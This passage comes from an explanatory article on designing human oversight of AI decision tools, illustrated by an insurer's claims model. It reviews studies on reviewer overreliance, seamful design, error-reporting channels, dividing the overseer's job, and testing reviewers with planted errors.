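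The people who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this exercise reduced overreliance most effectively, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the group did significantly better than the people who considered changed steps but not than those who did no exercise. The people who considered changed steps accepted the most faulty plans, yet users rated that exercise as more helpful. An insurer that chose a review screen based on its adjusters' preferences could therefore choose the less effective one.

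Deciding first also makes the adjuster do the work that the model was meant to save. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The insurer might start with fraud referrals, which are far fewer than payments and do more harm to an honest customer.

### Showing where the system is weak

Most software hides the joins between its parts. *Seamful design* shows some of them so that users can see where a system is uncertain or depends on a workaround. On the insurer's screen, a seam might be a note that the repair date came from a scanned bill in an unusual format.

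Ehsan and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Seamful XAI*. They worked with 43 AI practitioners and users on imagined cases, asking how a system might fail and what users would need to know about its weaknesses. They found the process helped participants foresee harms and trace their causes. They didn't test whether people using a finished interface catch more errors, which the insurer would need to know before paying for one.

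Buçinca and colleagues tested one part of the idea in their meal experiment. Some people also saw how confident the simulated AI was whenever it was unsure, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

A confidence score prompts an adjuster to be careful but doesn't make the claim easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. This suggests showing the adjuster the evidence itself. If a picture of the date on the original bill appeared beside the date the model had read, the adjuster could quickly compare the two. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend that systems display the exact passages they used and flag conflicting sources.

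This would only help with weaknesses the designers already knew about. If they also put a warning on every file, the adjusters would probably stop reading the warnings.

### Letting affected people report faults

A customer often has information that neither the model nor the adjuster has, such as when the garage repaired the car. A reporting channel can get that information to someone who can act on it, but only if the organization connects the report with the AI system's decision. The insurer's call center doesn't make that connection, because it files complaints about fraud referrals under "slow service".

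The insurer could tell customers which facts the model had relied on and ask them to correct any mistakes. If a letter gave the repair date as 5 April when it was 4 May, many honest customers would point out the error. Such letters would also help dishonest customers work out what had looked suspicious, so the insurer might have to include only simple facts such as dates and amounts.

Staff also need a way to report the errors they catch. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organizations record *near misses*, meaning errors that somebody stopped before they did harm. The clerk who corrects the model's dates before payments go out catches several a week. If the insurer counted them without cutting the clerk's hours in response, it would learn about the date problem with little extra effort.

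No trial has measured how many AI faults such channels reveal. A rise in reports would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean more faults or more willingness to report them. The insurer would still have to sample its payments, because customers rarely complain about being overpaid.

### Designing the overseer's job

The methods so far change what reviewers see or when they see it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked whether reviewing is a job people can do well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they describe workshops with four groups of psychologists and computer scientists, who checked how o4-mini, an OpenAI model, had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each.

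Many reviewers tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI was weak and looking for undeserved points there, or about checking that borderline cases were graded fairly. Some also liked concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but the worst errors are probably not in those tests.

Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues drew twelve design considerations from these wishes and from research on job satisfaction. The workshops explored what people need but did not compare how many errors they caught with different interfaces. Participants also did the job for only 20 minutes, while the insurer's motor adjuster has been doing it for most of a year.

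Dividing the job can make it more manageable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the correction of single cases from the search for patterns over time. Its example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist reviews the tool's result for each patient and can correct it immediately. A senior radiologist audits past decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. In a further layer, a compliance officer could use patients' reports to require the hospital to have the model retrained.

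This fits the insurer's date problem well. An adjuster who corrects one swapped date may reasonably give the claim no more thought. Someone who saw fifty corrections together would notice that they all involved the same repair shops. At present the claims manager is responsible for both jobs but has time for neither. The framework is a proposal by researchers from several fields, and its head-scan example is an illustration, not a trial. An organization that adopted it would also have to pay for the extra staff time.

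Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Kasneci and Kasneci propose more immediate tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to disagree with an AI system. They would measure the average review time per case, how often reviewers override the system or escalate a case, and how many planted errors they detect. They would also check past cases to see whether reviewers had been able to change the outcome.

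The planted errors are the most informative of these measures, because review time can rise without better checking, and an override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. As with the other frameworks, nobody has yet shown that organizations that adopt all of these measures catch more faults.

Authority is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a reviewer can find an error and still fail to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing this directly for major decisions at AI companies by giving staff deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they override. The insurer could run a similar test by tracking a planted claim after the adjuster reviews it. If the adjuster marks the payment as wrong but the system releases it the next day because the claims manager hasn't confirmed the override, the oversight has failed even though the adjuster was paying attention.
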